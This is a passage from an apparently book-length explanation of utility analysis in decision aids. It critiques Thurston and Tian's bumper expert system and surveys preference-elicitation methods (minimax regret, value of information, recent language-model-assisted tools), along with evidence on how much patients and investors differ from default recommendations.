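| Utility | 0.64 for the atypical user | 0.80 for the typical user | 0.80 for the atypical user |

The conventional system chose a simple one-piece bumper of stamped steel, as the manufacturer had for the actual vehicle. The rebuilt system made the same choice for the typical user. For the atypical user, it added a thermoset fascia, which ranked highest for appearance. The fascia made it possible to use foam or collapsing columns as energy absorbers. The truck had no impact standard to meet, but the atypical user still preferred more protection, and foam gave more than simple support brackets at a similar cost.

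The atypical user valued the new bumper as much as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best level of every attribute and a 20 percent chance of the worst. For the conventional bumper, the equivalent chance of the best levels was 64 percent. The two users' scores can't be compared, as was true of the earlier bumper buyers. Thurston and Tian don't give the utility curves or scaling constants, so the new bumper's gain over the conventional one can't be converted into dollars.

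### How much the truck result supports

Thurston and Tian conclude that their approach can improve selections for atypical users without making the system worse for typical ones. The comparison of 0.80 with 0.64 is weak evidence for this, because the rebuilt system picks the feasible bumper that scores highest on the user's utility function, and the comparison uses the same function. The plain steel bumper was among the feasible options, so the rebuilt system could at worst have tied. The gap does measure how much utility this user would lose by accepting the experts' default, if the utility function is right. An independent test might have asked real engineers which of the two bumpers they preferred, or followed up on their choices.

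The match for the typical user is more informative because it could have failed. If Thurston and Tian had deleted a technical rule by mistake, or left the typical user's preferences out of the utility function, the rebuilt system might have made an odd recommendation. But they constructed the typical user to represent the truck designer whom the conventional system assumed, so agreement was likely. They also report only one vehicle and one atypical user, too few to show how many engineers would receive different advice.

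Thurston and Tian attribute the different choices to risk attitude, but the two users may also have differed in their trade-offs. Thurston and Tian describe the typical user as unwilling to spend much on performance or weight, a trade-off that would apply even if every cost were certain. The atypical user's bumper ranked first largely because of its appearance and protection, as it might for someone who simply cared more about them. The foam became an option only once the fascia was chosen, and it offered more protection for about the same money, so choosing it isn't separate evidence of a difference in risk attitude.

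A simple check would have been to replace each uncertain attribute with its average, as in the earlier example of the two bumper buyers, and rerun the system for both users. If the typical truck designer had still rejected the fascia when its cost was certain, something other than risk attitude would have to explain the rejection.

Assuming that attributes are statistically independent can also distort the scores. Suppose a new plastic has an even chance of working as hoped, with the best cost and the best weight, or of needing a thicker beam, with the worst of both. Its expected utility is 0.5 for any user. For a user with scaling constants of 0.6 for cost and 0.5 for weight, assuming independence gives 0.525, because the calculation includes two impossible outcomes, a cheap but heavy beam and a light but expensive one. The system would then recommend the plastic over a safe design with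 a utility of 0.51, even though the safe design is better. The error disappears when K is 0 and grows as the attributes interact more strongly.

### Preferences inside technical requirements

The method also relies on a clean split between objective and subjective rules, which may be hard to make for the design restriction rules about lead time. An expert who says that a plastic "can't be ready in three years" may mean it has a 10 percent chance of missing the deadline. Rejecting the plastic for that reason is a judgment about risk, even though the rule looks like a fact about manufacturing. Thurston and Tian's method would probably keep the rule in the system, so a user willing to take that chance would never see the plastic as an option.

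In 1982 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration halved the speed at which car bumpers had to withstand a straight impact, from 5 to 2.5 miles per hour. *An Evaluation of the Bumper Standard* (La Heist and Ephraim, 1987) describes the trade-off behind the change. The agency expected weaker bumpers to add $76 to a car's lifetime repair costs but save $91 on the bumpers themselves. Manufacturers responded differently to the new minimum, and only 35 percent of cars sold in 1983 had weaker bumpers than their predecessors. The share rose to slightly over half in 1984.

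A decision aid has to reject an illegal bumper, whatever the user prefers. The 2.5-mile-per-hour test is still law for most passenger cars, according to *Bumper Standard* in the eCFR, the federal government's online text of its regulations. Thurston and Tian's system handled legal limits well by letting the user choose among several impact ratings, including none. The difficulty is with margins that an expert adds to the legal limit and records as requirements. A builder can look for these by asking the expert what would happen if a design narrowly missed the requirement. If the answer is "it would probably be fine", the rule contains a preference about risk.

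However, removing every such margin would be a mistake. Engineers often use safety factors, such as making a part twice as strong as the expected load requires. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that these are indispensable against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. Expected utility can't replace a safety factor in those cases, because calculating it requires probabilities.

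### Utility analysis and fuzzy sets

Engineers could also use fuzzy set theory to account for vague goals and uncertain performance. In this theory, a design can belong to a category such as "low cost" to a degree between 0 and 1. Thurston and Tian list several advantages. An engineer can describe a design as "high" or "low" on an attribute before anyone knows its cost in dollars or its weight in pounds. The best level of an attribute can lie in the middle of its range, whereas their utility method requires that more is always better or always worse. The weights can also be vague, while a utility analyst has to use exact scaling constants and then vary them to see whether the ranking changes.

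Thurston and Tian recommend fuzzy sets for the earliest stage of a project, when only verbal descriptions exist, and for groups that need to reach agreement. They recommend utility analysis for later rounds of redesign because it uses probabilities for uncertain performance and quantifies how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another, which helps an engineer decide what to improve next.

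In *Method of imprecision compared to utility theory for design selection problems*, Otto and Antonsson (1993) defended a related method that also rates each attribute from 0 to 1. It can score a design by its worst rating or by multiplying its ratings, so a rating of 0 on one attribute can't be offset by the others. They considered this more appropriate for attributes such as stress limits or a maximum allowed cost.

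The earlier example of the bumper buyers shows the drawback. The plain bumper has the worst appearance of the options, so its appearance rating is 0 and its overall score would be 0 under either rule. The covered bumper would therefore score higher at any price below the $100 limit, although the risk-averse buyer prefers the plain one at current prices. Otto and Antonsson's concern is also less serious for a system like Thurston and Tian's, because its design restriction rules can reject a bumper that exceeds a stress limit before the utility function ranks the rest.

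*Fuzzy logic and utility theory for multiobjective optimization of automotive joints*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, applied both approaches to the joint between the post behind a real car's front door and the sill below it. Both could balance conflicting goals, but only the utility method required the user to state the trade-offs precisely. The fuzzy methods are easier to use because the user doesn't have to define the trade-offs explicitly. The formula the builder chose for combining the ratings sets them instead, so the user is again relying on someone else's preferences.

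### Later work in engineering design

*Incorporating end-users' attitudes towards uncertainty into an expert system* (1992) describes a more convenient form of Thurston and Tian's approach, in which the user states preferences through a spreadsheet and the rules contain only technical expertise. *Optimization of design utility* (1994) returns to the bumper beam, but it calculates the thickness that gives the best combination of weight, deflection and cost instead of choosing among materials.

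Hazelrigg (2014), in *Not So Subtle Subtleties Regarding Preferences*, describes a similar shift across engineering design over the previous two decades, from seeing design as problem solving to seeing it as decision making. Selva, Cameron and Crawley (2014), in *A Rule-Based Method for Scalable and Traceable Evaluation of System Architectures*, kept preferences as logical rules instead of putting them into a utility function. They also added a way to trace how each rule contributed to a design's value, which makes the advice easier to explain than a formula does. They demonstrated the method on Earth-observing satellites.

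Abbas and Cadenbach (2018), in *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, object that many engineering studies include attributes that matter only because they affect another attribute, as maintenance cost did for the house buyer. They suggest asking whether a company would accept less profit in exchange for a better level of the attribute. A truck manufacturer probably would not give up profit for a better-looking bumper, since appearance matters to it only because good-looking trucks may sell better. Appearance then belongs in the sales forecast, and the company needs a utility function only for profit. An engineer's own liking for a thermoset fascia would not matter unless customers shared it.

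Abbas and Cadenbach also criticize Thurston for writing that the independence conditions concern preferences and not the physical object. In their example, the cost of a machined part depends on the machining time, the price of the cutting tool and how long the tool lasts. If a risk-averse company treated these as utility independent, it would have to be indifferent between two prospects it values at $615 and $515. Thurston's statement is correct as a definition, but when someone cares about several attributes only for their effect on profit, physical and commercial facts determine that person's preferences. The builder of a decision aid would then do better to model those effects than to ask about each attribute separately.

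Thurston (2001), in *Real and misconceived limitations to decision based design with utility analysis*, described objections about independence and the form of the utility function as common misconceptions. In Thurston's view, the real limitations are in coming up with the initial design, engineering analysis and group decisions. The bumper system had the first of these limitations, because it could rank only the configurations that its experts had already thought of.

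In *Risk attitudes in risk-based design*, Van Bossuyt, Hoyle and colleagues (2012) measured risk attitude with a psychological questionnaire about engineering risks instead of lottery questions, and derived utility functions from the answers. In a simplified space mission, using these functions changed some decisions that engineers would otherwise have based on averages. They call the method "aspirational rather than predictive", so it isn't meant to forecast what an engineer would do.

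Avşar, Stern and Grogan (2022), in *Measuring Risk Attitudes for Strategic Decision-Making in a Collaborative Engineering Design Process*, tested whether people's answers to lottery questions predict their design choices. They gave 124 people, most of them first-year students, eight lottery questions and then 29 design tasks. In each task, choosing an existing technology earned 50 points for certain. Choosing a new one earned 60 to 80 points if a computer-controlled partner adopted it too, but could lose points if the partner didn't. A model that assumed everyone was risk-neutral predicted 62.2 percent of the choices. Using each person's lottery answers raised this only to 63.3 percent.

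Risk attitudes inferred from the tasks themselves did much better, at 77.5 percent, but the researchers had fitted them to the same choices they were predicting, a weakness shared by the truck comparison. The near absence of correlation between the two measures of risk attitude is more informative. The tasks required participants to guess what a partner would do, which a lottery question doesn't cover. An engineer choosing a bumper material has no such partner. Avşar and colleagues also suspect that some participants calculated averages because they thought an engineer should give a risk-neutral answer.

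## The case for asking only what the decision requires

Thurston and Tian's system needed an engineer's complete utility function before it could rank any bumpers. A complete function covers every combination of outcomes, but most users choose among only a few options. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, consider complete preference information laborious to collect and usually unnecessary for finding the best option. They propose treating questioning and deciding as a single process, in which the improvement in the decision has to justify the effort of answering.

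The sensitivity analysis for the two bumper buyers shows that asking only what the decision requires could save effort. The builder needed to know only whether their answers about the coin flip between $40 and $100 were above or below about $74, not the exact figures. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, adds that some outcomes cannot occur in a given case, so their utilities don't affect the decision.

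### Discarding options without the scaling constants

Some options are worse than another option for almost any user, so the builder can rule them out without asking anything. If the covered bumper were equally likely to cost $50 or $60, for example, it would look better than the $60 plain bumper and never cost more. The builder can rule out more options if the user makes a general statement about risk. A buyer who says only that they are risk-averse about cost should prefer the covered bumper at a sure $70 to the same bumper at an even chance of $50 or $90, whatever the exact shape of their utility curve.

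Ha and Haddawy's *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013, first presented in 1997) assumes that the builder has the user's utility curve for each attribute but none of the scaling constants. Their program calculates each option's expected utility on each attribute separately. If the utility function is additive and option A scores at least as high as option B on every attribute, A is at least as good overall, because no scaling constant is negative. The program can then discard B without asking about any trade-off.

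This shortcut can fail when attributes interact. Suppose a patient with a bad knee considers treatment worthless unless it improves both pain and stiffness, so that overall utility is the product of the two single-attribute utilities. One treatment has an even chance of curing only the pain or only the stiffness, so its expected utility is 1/2 on each attribute. A second treatment has a one-in-four chance of each of those results, and otherwise improves both attributes to a level with a utility of 1/3. Its expected utility is 5/12 on each attribute, so the shortcut would discard it. But the first treatment always leaves one problem uncured, so its overall expected utility is 0, while the second treatment's is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that the shortcut is safe for a multilinear utility function if the attributes are statistically independent under each option.

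If too many options remain, the program prompts the user for one trade-off between the two attributes that rank those options most differently, because that trade-off is likely to eliminate the most options. The program uses the answer to merge the two attributes into one, then checks for more options to discard. In 500 simulated problems, the first pair chosen this way eliminated on average 89 percent as many options as the best possible pair, compared with 65 percent for a random pair.

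Ha and Haddawy also applied the program to 1,022 strategies for managing blood clots in the deep veins. The attributes were death, a clot reaching the lungs, bleeding and cost. Without any answers about trade-offs, the program cut the list to 91. Adding the trade-off between bleeding and a clot in the lungs cut it to 25, and adding a further trade-off involving death cut it to 4.

The saving in this test was smaller than it looks. The questions gave the scaling constants for three attributes, which in an additive function also determines the constant for cost. Eliciting all the constants would have taken no more questions. Ha and Haddawy also assumed a straight-line utility for cost, which makes every patient risk-neutral about money, so the builder still supplied that part of the risk attitude in this test.

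A second paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013; first presented in 1999), describes a method that lets the user compare whole options. Many people can say which of two films they preferred but not how much they value the costume designer. The program turns each choice into an inequality that the unknown scaling constants must satisfy. For example, a buyer who prefers a plain-looking bumper at $40 to the best finish at $100 must have a larger constant for cost than for appearance. The program can then discard any option that is worse than another for every set of constants that fits the answers. If no set fits all the answers, the user has contradicted themselves, and Ha and Haddawy left open how to decide which answer is at fault.

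### Limiting the worst-case loss

Even after discarding the clearly inferior options, the builder may have several left and nothing to recommend. *UCP-Networks* (2013) uses minimax regret to choose among them. An option's regret is the expected utility a user loses by taking it instead of the option that is best for them. Its maximum regret is the largest loss that is possible given what the builder knows:

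maximum regret of x = the largest value of U(y) − U(x),

taken over every available option y and every utility function U that fits the user's answers so far. The builder recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a bumper buyer has given the three answers shared by the two buyers in the example but has not answered the question about a gamble on cost. The builder assumes an exponential curve with a risk coefficient c between 0 (risk-neutral) and 3. Of the two buyers in the example, the risk-averse one had a c of 2.

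| Risk coefficient c | Utility of plain bumper | Utility of covered bumper | Regret if plain | Regret if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4125 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4323 | 0.4324 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4619 | 0.4520 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.5110 | 0.4890 | 0 | 0.0220 |
| 2.75 | 0.5385 | 0.5140 | 0 | 0.0245 |
| 3 | 0.5460 | 0.5218 | 0 | 0.0242 |

The plain bumper's maximum regret is 0.0125, which occurs if the buyer is risk-neutral. The covered bumper's maximum regret is 0.0245, which occurs at a risk coefficient of about 2.75. The builder should therefore recommend the plain bumper.

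These two figures come from different utility functions, so the builder should convert them to money before comparing them. The plain bumper is still the safer recommendation, because it could cost a risk-neutral buyer the equivalent of $1.30, while the covered bumper could cost a very cautious buyer about $2.50.

The builder can settle the choice without learning the buyer's exact risk attitude by asking one more question, whether the buyer would rather pay a sure $74 than flip a coin between paying $40 and paying $100. The two bumpers tie when c is about 0.51, a certainty equivalent of $73.76. A buyer who would rather pay the $74 has a c of at least 0.54 and should choose the plain bumper. A buyer who would rather flip the coin should choose the covered one, with a possible regret of less than 0.001.

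Braziunas and Boutilier rely on yes-or-no questions of this kind. Each answer only bounds an outcome's utility, so the user never has to find an exact point of indifference. Because people have trouble comparing outcomes on more than five or six attributes, most of the questions involve a small group of attributes. The user considers whole outcomes only to put the groups on a common scale, which requires knowing the utilities of two outcomes per group.

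Wang and Boutilier compared several procedures for choosing gamble questions so that maximum regret falls quickly. The builder can stop asking questions when maximum regret, the largest possible loss from following the recommendation, is too small to matter. A user who gives up early can still get a recommendation, along with a limit on that loss.

### Asking the question with the highest expected value

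Minimax regret gives a rare risk attitude as much influence as a common one. A builder who has data on other people's preferences can do better on average. Chajewska had earlier used clusters of utility functions for the prenatal testing decision. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) replaces the clusters with a probability distribution over all the utility functions a woman might have, estimated from a database of other people's answers.

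Their program first finds the testing strategy that is best on average over this distribution. It then draws many utility functions at random and calculates how much worse that strategy is than the best one for each. The average of these losses estimates the expected loss from stopping there. If it is below a set threshold, the program recommends the strategy. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest expected value, revises the distribution to fit the answer and starts again.

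The value of a question is the expected improvement in the decision. Suppose a builder's data show that 80 percent of bumper buyers are like the risk-averse buyer and 20 percent are like the risk-neutral one. Without asking, the builder should recommend the plain bumper, which leaves a 20 percent chance of a $1.30 loss, or 26 cents on average. A reliable answer to the $74 question would remove this loss, so the question is worth 26 cents per bumper. That may be too little to justify asking someone who is buying one bumper, but it is enough to justify asking a manufacturer ordering 100,000.

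A gamble question can use any of the infinitely many probabilities between 0 and 1, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are statistically independent, the program only has to consider probabilities at which two strategies tie. The $74 in the bumper example comes from the same kind of tie. The builder would learn something about how cautious the buyer is by asking about $95, but most buyers would give the same answer whichever bumper suited them.

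The program can also move to a new outcome after each answer, instead of finding one point of indifference at a time, as the satellite interview did. The prenatal model has more than 70 possible outcomes, so finding an exact point for each would take hours.

Boutilier points out a weakness in choosing questions one at a time. Suppose surgery is the best treatment only for patients who both strongly dislike pain and have little fear of the operation, and both traits are uncommon. Learning about either trait alone would not change the recommendation, so each question appears worthless and the program asks neither. Asking both could reveal that a patient should have surgery.

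His solution is to plan the whole sequence of questions in advance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices when the true situation, here the user's utility function, is hidden. At each step, the program can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a recommendation, which ends the process. The model also includes a probability that the user answers a question wrongly. Planning this far ahead requires a great deal of computation, but the builder can do most of it before any user arrives.

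### Recent methods and what they leave out about risk

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 finds better ways to learn a user's trade-offs, but little of it measures risk attitude.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test with real people. The study surveyed members of academic communities about what the US system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared pairs of results for the whole system on six measures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. For each pair, they chose one result or said the two were too close to call. A program used each answer to rule out some of the possible weights on the measures.

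The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions, with a range of 17 to 74. Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers left them out of the results. Nearly half of those who started therefore got no utility function. A builder who needed to give them only one recommendation could have based it on the answers they had already provided.

Each person who finished then answered ten more questions as a check. Their utility functions predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80.0 percent excluding pairs they had called too close to choose between. Many of the errors involved pairs of results that were almost equally good. If predictions that favored the wrong result by no more than 0.1 in utility are counted as correct, accuracy rises to 91.2 percent.

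Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in their own words. The researchers gave three language models these explanations, along with the participants' earlier choices, and had them predict the check answers. The best result was 79.2 percent correct, compared with 82.3 percent for the simple weighted sums. This suggests that the explanations added little to what the choices already showed, although a difference of four answers out of 130 doesn't show that language models are worse at this task.

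Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximize the resulting utility. In a simulation of nine months of transplants, this policy achieved 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, while the current US rules achieved 66 percent. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92 percent without any elicitation. A sensible default therefore provided most of the improvement over the current rules, although the policy based on participants' weights did better for disadvantaged patients.

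All the questions were about trade-offs under certainty. Participants compared one definite set of survival and transplant rates with another. They never had to choose between a safe policy and one that might turn out much better or much worse, so a decision aid could not use these weights to judge a risky reform.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, cover risk attitude, but only for one attribute at a time. A polyhedral method treats the possible weights as a region in space, and each choice the user makes between two options cuts away part of that region. Earlier versions chose the pair of options first, which determined the cut. Wei and colleagues choose the cuts first and then construct pairs of options that produce them. The cuts are at right angles to one another and pass through the center of the smallest ball that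 encloses the region. This guarantees that the region's width shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each round.

For several attributes, Wei and colleagues' method finds the weights of a linear function under certainty. For a single attribute such as money, it uses choices between lotteries to find a curved utility function, which does measure risk attitude. They do not combine the two into a multiattribute function with curves and interactions. The method assumes that users never make a mistake, and they tested it by computer simulation.

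Language models can put questions in ordinary words. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one to ask about people's taste in films. They took written profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific. For each piece, a larger model wrote a question that would have revealed it. The researchers then trained the smaller model on the reverse sequence, so that it learned to start with broad questions, such as which genres a person likes, before asking about details such as favorite directors. Another language model simulated the user. The resulting profile lists the user's tastes but doesn't cover trade-offs between attributes or attitudes to risk.

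*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a decision aid for risky choices, with a system that recommends investment portfolios. The system represents the user with 200 possible sets of weights and updates their probabilities after each answer. A language model words the questions and interprets free-text replies, while a separate calculation picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. The user may have to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more or confirm a firm rule.

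The researchers tested the system on five simulated investors with 75 portfolios to choose from. After one round of questioning, its recommendations had an average regret of 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five rounds, regret fell to 0.038, more than 90 percent below both. But for two of the investors, regret rose again in later rounds, and a version limited to comparing portfolios ended up with better recommendations.

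GUIDE labels one of the user's weights "risk tolerance", but it works like a weight on any other attribute. It combines a portfolio's scores for risk level, volatility and share of stocks, all treated as known features. The weight can stand in for risk attitude when the user is choosing among similar portfolios, just as the risk premium for a small gamble depends on its variance. It doesn't provide a certainty equivalent for a gamble outside the list of portfolios, such as an even chance of losing half one's savings.

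### Dependence on the builder's starting assumptions

Critics can object that a method that asks users very little must get the rest of its information elsewhere. GUIDE takes its starting weights from a national survey of investors, matched to the user's segment of the population, and it assumes that cryptocurrency owners tend to have a high tolerance for risk. These weights and assumptions are still a kind of profile, with the same problem for atypical users. The simulated investors included an aggressive young person and a conservative retiree, who fit the usual pattern, but not a retiree who welcomes risk.

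A starting distribution, unlike a profile, changes as the user answers, but only if the program asks. If 99 percent of bumper buyers were risk-averse, the $74 question would be worth just 1.3 cents on average. A program that weighed this against the user's time would skip the question and recommend the plain bumper to everyone, and the rare risk-neutral buyer would get the wrong advice without warning.

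Builders can also inspect and change these assumptions more easily than those in an expert rule. GUIDE shows the developer each assumption drawn from the survey as an English sentence, which the developer can edit or reject. In the simulations, adding the survey data to the most basic version hardly changed how quickly its regret fell. The large gains came once the system could also discover which considerations mattered to the user.

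Minimax regret needs no data on other people, but it depends on the range of utility functions the builder allows. If the builder had assumed a risk coefficient between 0 and 1 in the bumper example, the covered bumper's maximum regret would have been 0.0099. That is below the plain bumper's 0.0125, so the aid would have recommended the covered bumper to a buyer who hadn't yet answered. A builder can combine the two approaches by using data on other people to choose the questions, then stopping only when the maximum regret over a wide range is also small. This protects atypical users, but everyone else has to answer a few more questions.

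### Mistaken answers and new decisions

When one answer decides the recommendation, a single mistake can make the recommendation wrong. A risk-averse buyer who ends up with the covered bumper loses the equivalent of about $2.30, and 80 percent of buyers in the example are risk-averse. If one buyer in ten answers the $74 question wrongly, following the answers loses an average of 21 cents per buyer, compared with 26 cents from not asking, so the question is worth only 5 cents. If more than about one answer in eight were wrong, the builder would do better to ignore the answers and recommend the plain bumper to everyone.

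This calculation assumes that all buyers are equally likely to make a mistake. Chajewska and colleagues observe that people's answers are more reliable the further they are from their point of indifference. A buyer whose true certainty equivalent is $75 may well give the wrong answer, but loses little by it because the two bumpers are almost equally good for that buyer. A buyer at $90 would lose more but is unlikely to answer wrongly. Builders can also treat every answer as provisional. Boutilier's model lowers the probability of a utility function that conflicts with an answer instead of ruling it out, and later answers can raise that probability again. Neither point helps if the way a question is asked pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

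Another difficulty, raised by Zilberstein and colleagues, is that a small regret for one set of options does not guarantee a small regret for another. They wanted weights that would still be useful when the available policies changed, which is partly why their participants answered about 40 questions. A full utility function may therefore be worth the effort for an engineer who chooses bumpers every month, but not for a patient who will face a decision once.

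Partial answers can still help with later decisions as long as the user's preferences stay the same. Suppose the supplier announces that the covered bumper is now equally likely to cost $40 or $100. The certainty equivalent at which the two bumpers tie then falls from $74 to about $71. A buyer who was willing to pay the sure $74 should still choose the plain bumper, without answering another question. A buyer who preferred the coin flip needs one more question, about a sure $71.

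## Whether users differ enough to change the recommendation

Asking users about their preferences is worthwhile only if the answers would often change the recommendation, and by enough to matter. In the prenatal testing study, four plans were enough for 55 women with different utility functions. Defaults can therefore be defended even if people differ, as long as the usual recommendation rarely leaves anyone much worse off.

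The dispute is over each user's regret from following the default, meaning the loss measured by that user's own utility function. To judge a default, a builder must convert these losses into a unit comparable across people, such as dollars or days of healthy life, and then find their average over everyone who uses the aid, and preferably their spread. Thurston and Tian's gap between 0.80 and 0.64 is the loss for only one atypical truck designer.

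### Surgery or radiation

Some patients with lung cancer can choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery may offer a better chance of surviving five years and a longer life on average, but carries an immediate risk of death. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to that risk. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data for the two treatments, radiation appeared to be the better choice for several patients.

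An example with invented figures shows how risk-averse a patient must be for the recommendation to change. Suppose surgery kills 10 percent of patients immediately and gives the rest seven more years, while radiation gives everyone five. Surgery averages 6.3 years, so a risk-neutral patient should choose it. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and seven years a utility of 1, surgery has an expected utility of 0.9 for every patient, and radiation is better only for someone who gives five years a utility above 0.9. A patient whose utility is proportional to the square root of the years lived gives it about 0.85 and should still have surgery, despite being clearly risk-averse. A patient who cares mostly about the next few years, perhaps to see a child finish school, might give it 0.95 and should have radiation. Recommending surgery to that patient lowers their expected utility by 0.05, the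 same loss as adding five percentage points to surgery's risk of immediate death.

McNeil and colleagues' interviews therefore count against a default based only on five-year survival, though they don't show how large the average loss would be. Some of the patients' aversion may also have come from how the interviewers described the treatments. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) later found that surgery appealed to people more relative to radiation when they read about the chance of living instead of the chance of dying.

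Patients can also disagree about an outcome that involves no gamble. Some cancer operations leave the patient with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. In *Whose utilities for decision analysis?*, Boyd and colleagues (1990) compared such an operation with radiotherapy, which avoids the colostomy. People assigned different utilities to life with a colostomy, and these differences substantially changed the expected value of the two treatments. A builder who measured only risk attitude would miss this disagreement, because it concerns a trade-off.

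### Warfarin or aspirin

The best medical evidence on whole groups of patients concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Warfarin prevents more strokes than aspirin but causes more bleeding and requires regular blood tests. Clinical guidelines recommend one drug or the other based largely on the patient's risk of stroke.

*The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation* (2000) describes a study of 260 randomly selected patients aged 70 to 85 from eight general practices in Avon, England. The researchers interviewed patients and combined each one's probabilities and utilities in a decision tree. They compared the results with guidelines using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.25 or less. If a guideline and the decision trees each favored warfarin for half the patients,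 a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 62.5 percent of patients, compared with 50 percent by chance. Because the researchers chose patients at random, hand-picked cases can't explain the disagreement.

*Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. The studies used three methods, and with each one, the stroke risk at which patients began to prefer warfarin varied widely. In six of the eight studies, fewer patients would take warfarin than the guidelines recommended. A builder could correct this overall gap without asking users about their preferences, by raising the stroke risk at which the aid's default switches to warfarin.

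Changing the default does not remove the differences between patients. If the risk of stroke on aspirin is 1 percent a year, about half of patients would prefer warfarin, so either drug is the wrong default for about half. At 2 percent a year, two thirds would prefer warfarin, so even the better default is wrong for one third.

Counting wrong recommendations overstates the harm, however, because some of those patients are almost indifferent. The review's figures imply that warfarin prevents roughly half of the strokes that occur on aspirin, so at a stroke rate of 2 percent it lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point. Suppose one patient would take warfarin only if it lowered the risk by at least 1.1 points, and another only if it lowered the risk by at least 3 points. Both should take aspirin. If they take warfarin by default, the first loses the equivalent of a 0.1-point rise in the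 yearly risk of stroke, and the second loses twenty times as much, the equivalent of a 2-point rise.

In *Cost-effectiveness of preference-based antithrombotic therapy for patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation*, Gage, Cardinalli and Owens (1998) come closest to measuring the average loss. They projected ten years of treatment for 65-year-olds and compared giving everyone warfarin with giving each patient whichever drug had the better result by that patient's own preferences. They measured results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in full health.

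| Other risk factors for stroke | Average gain from following preferences | Change in medical spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 QALY (about 18 days) | saves $670 |
| One | 0.02 QALY (about 7 days) | saves $90 |
| Several | little | increases |

The average gain of eighteen days of healthy life over ten years is small, but it came from the minority of patients who would do better on aspirin. If they made up one patient in five, each gained about three months.

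The table also suggests that visible traits, such as the number of risk factors, are more useful for deciding when to ask about a patient's preferences than for guessing them. A patient with several risk factors has such a high risk of stroke that warfarin is the better choice under most preferences, so the builder can skip the questions.

These gains are projections that assume patients take the drug as prescribed and the utilities represent their preferences correctly. Many patients now take newer anticoagulants instead of warfarin, so fewer people face the choice these figures describe.

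### Canadian investors and their advisers

Financial advisers routinely ask clients about risk, so researchers can check whether the answers affect the advice. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) studied the accounts of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers. The records included each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

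The advisers responded to risk tolerance. The least tolerant clients held an average of 40 percent of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most tolerant held 80 percent. But all the recorded client traits together explained only 13 percent of the variation in this share. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32 percent. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th raised the share of a client's portfolio in risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most tolerant clients.

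One possible explanation is that cautious clients choose cautious advisers, so the adviser's identity reflects preferences missing from the records. Foerster and colleagues tested this with clients who had switched advisers. Allowing each client a fixed level of risk, which captures any lasting preference, recorded or not, explained 30 percent of the variation. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 45 percent, so the advisers themselves had a large effect. *Retail Financial Advice* reports the same pattern in the version published in 2017.

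Over half of the advisers kept their own investments at the firm they worked for. For these advisers, the risk in their own portfolio was by far the strongest predictor of the risk in their clients' portfolios. They probably believed in their advice. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) found that most advisers invested their own money just as they advised clients to, including in expensive funds that did them no good. An expert who writes rules for a decision aid could also build personal preferences into the rules in good faith.

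Foerster and colleagues' results show that clients often got a risk level that had little to do with them, but not how much this cost them. The formula for the risk premium gives a rough idea. Suppose stocks earn 6 percent a year more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and each client has $100,000. The yearly loss is then

loss = (amount misplaced)² × 0.04 / (2 × risk tolerance),

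where 0.04 is the variance of the return on each dollar. A client whose best share in stocks is 60 percent has a risk tolerance of $40,000. For the clients in the table, the corresponding figures are about $27,000, $40,000 and $53,000.

| Client's best share in stocks | Yearly loss with 40% in stocks | Yearly loss with 60% | Yearly loss with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $300 | $1,200 |
| 60% | $200 | $0 | $200 |
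| 80% | $600 | $150 | $0 |

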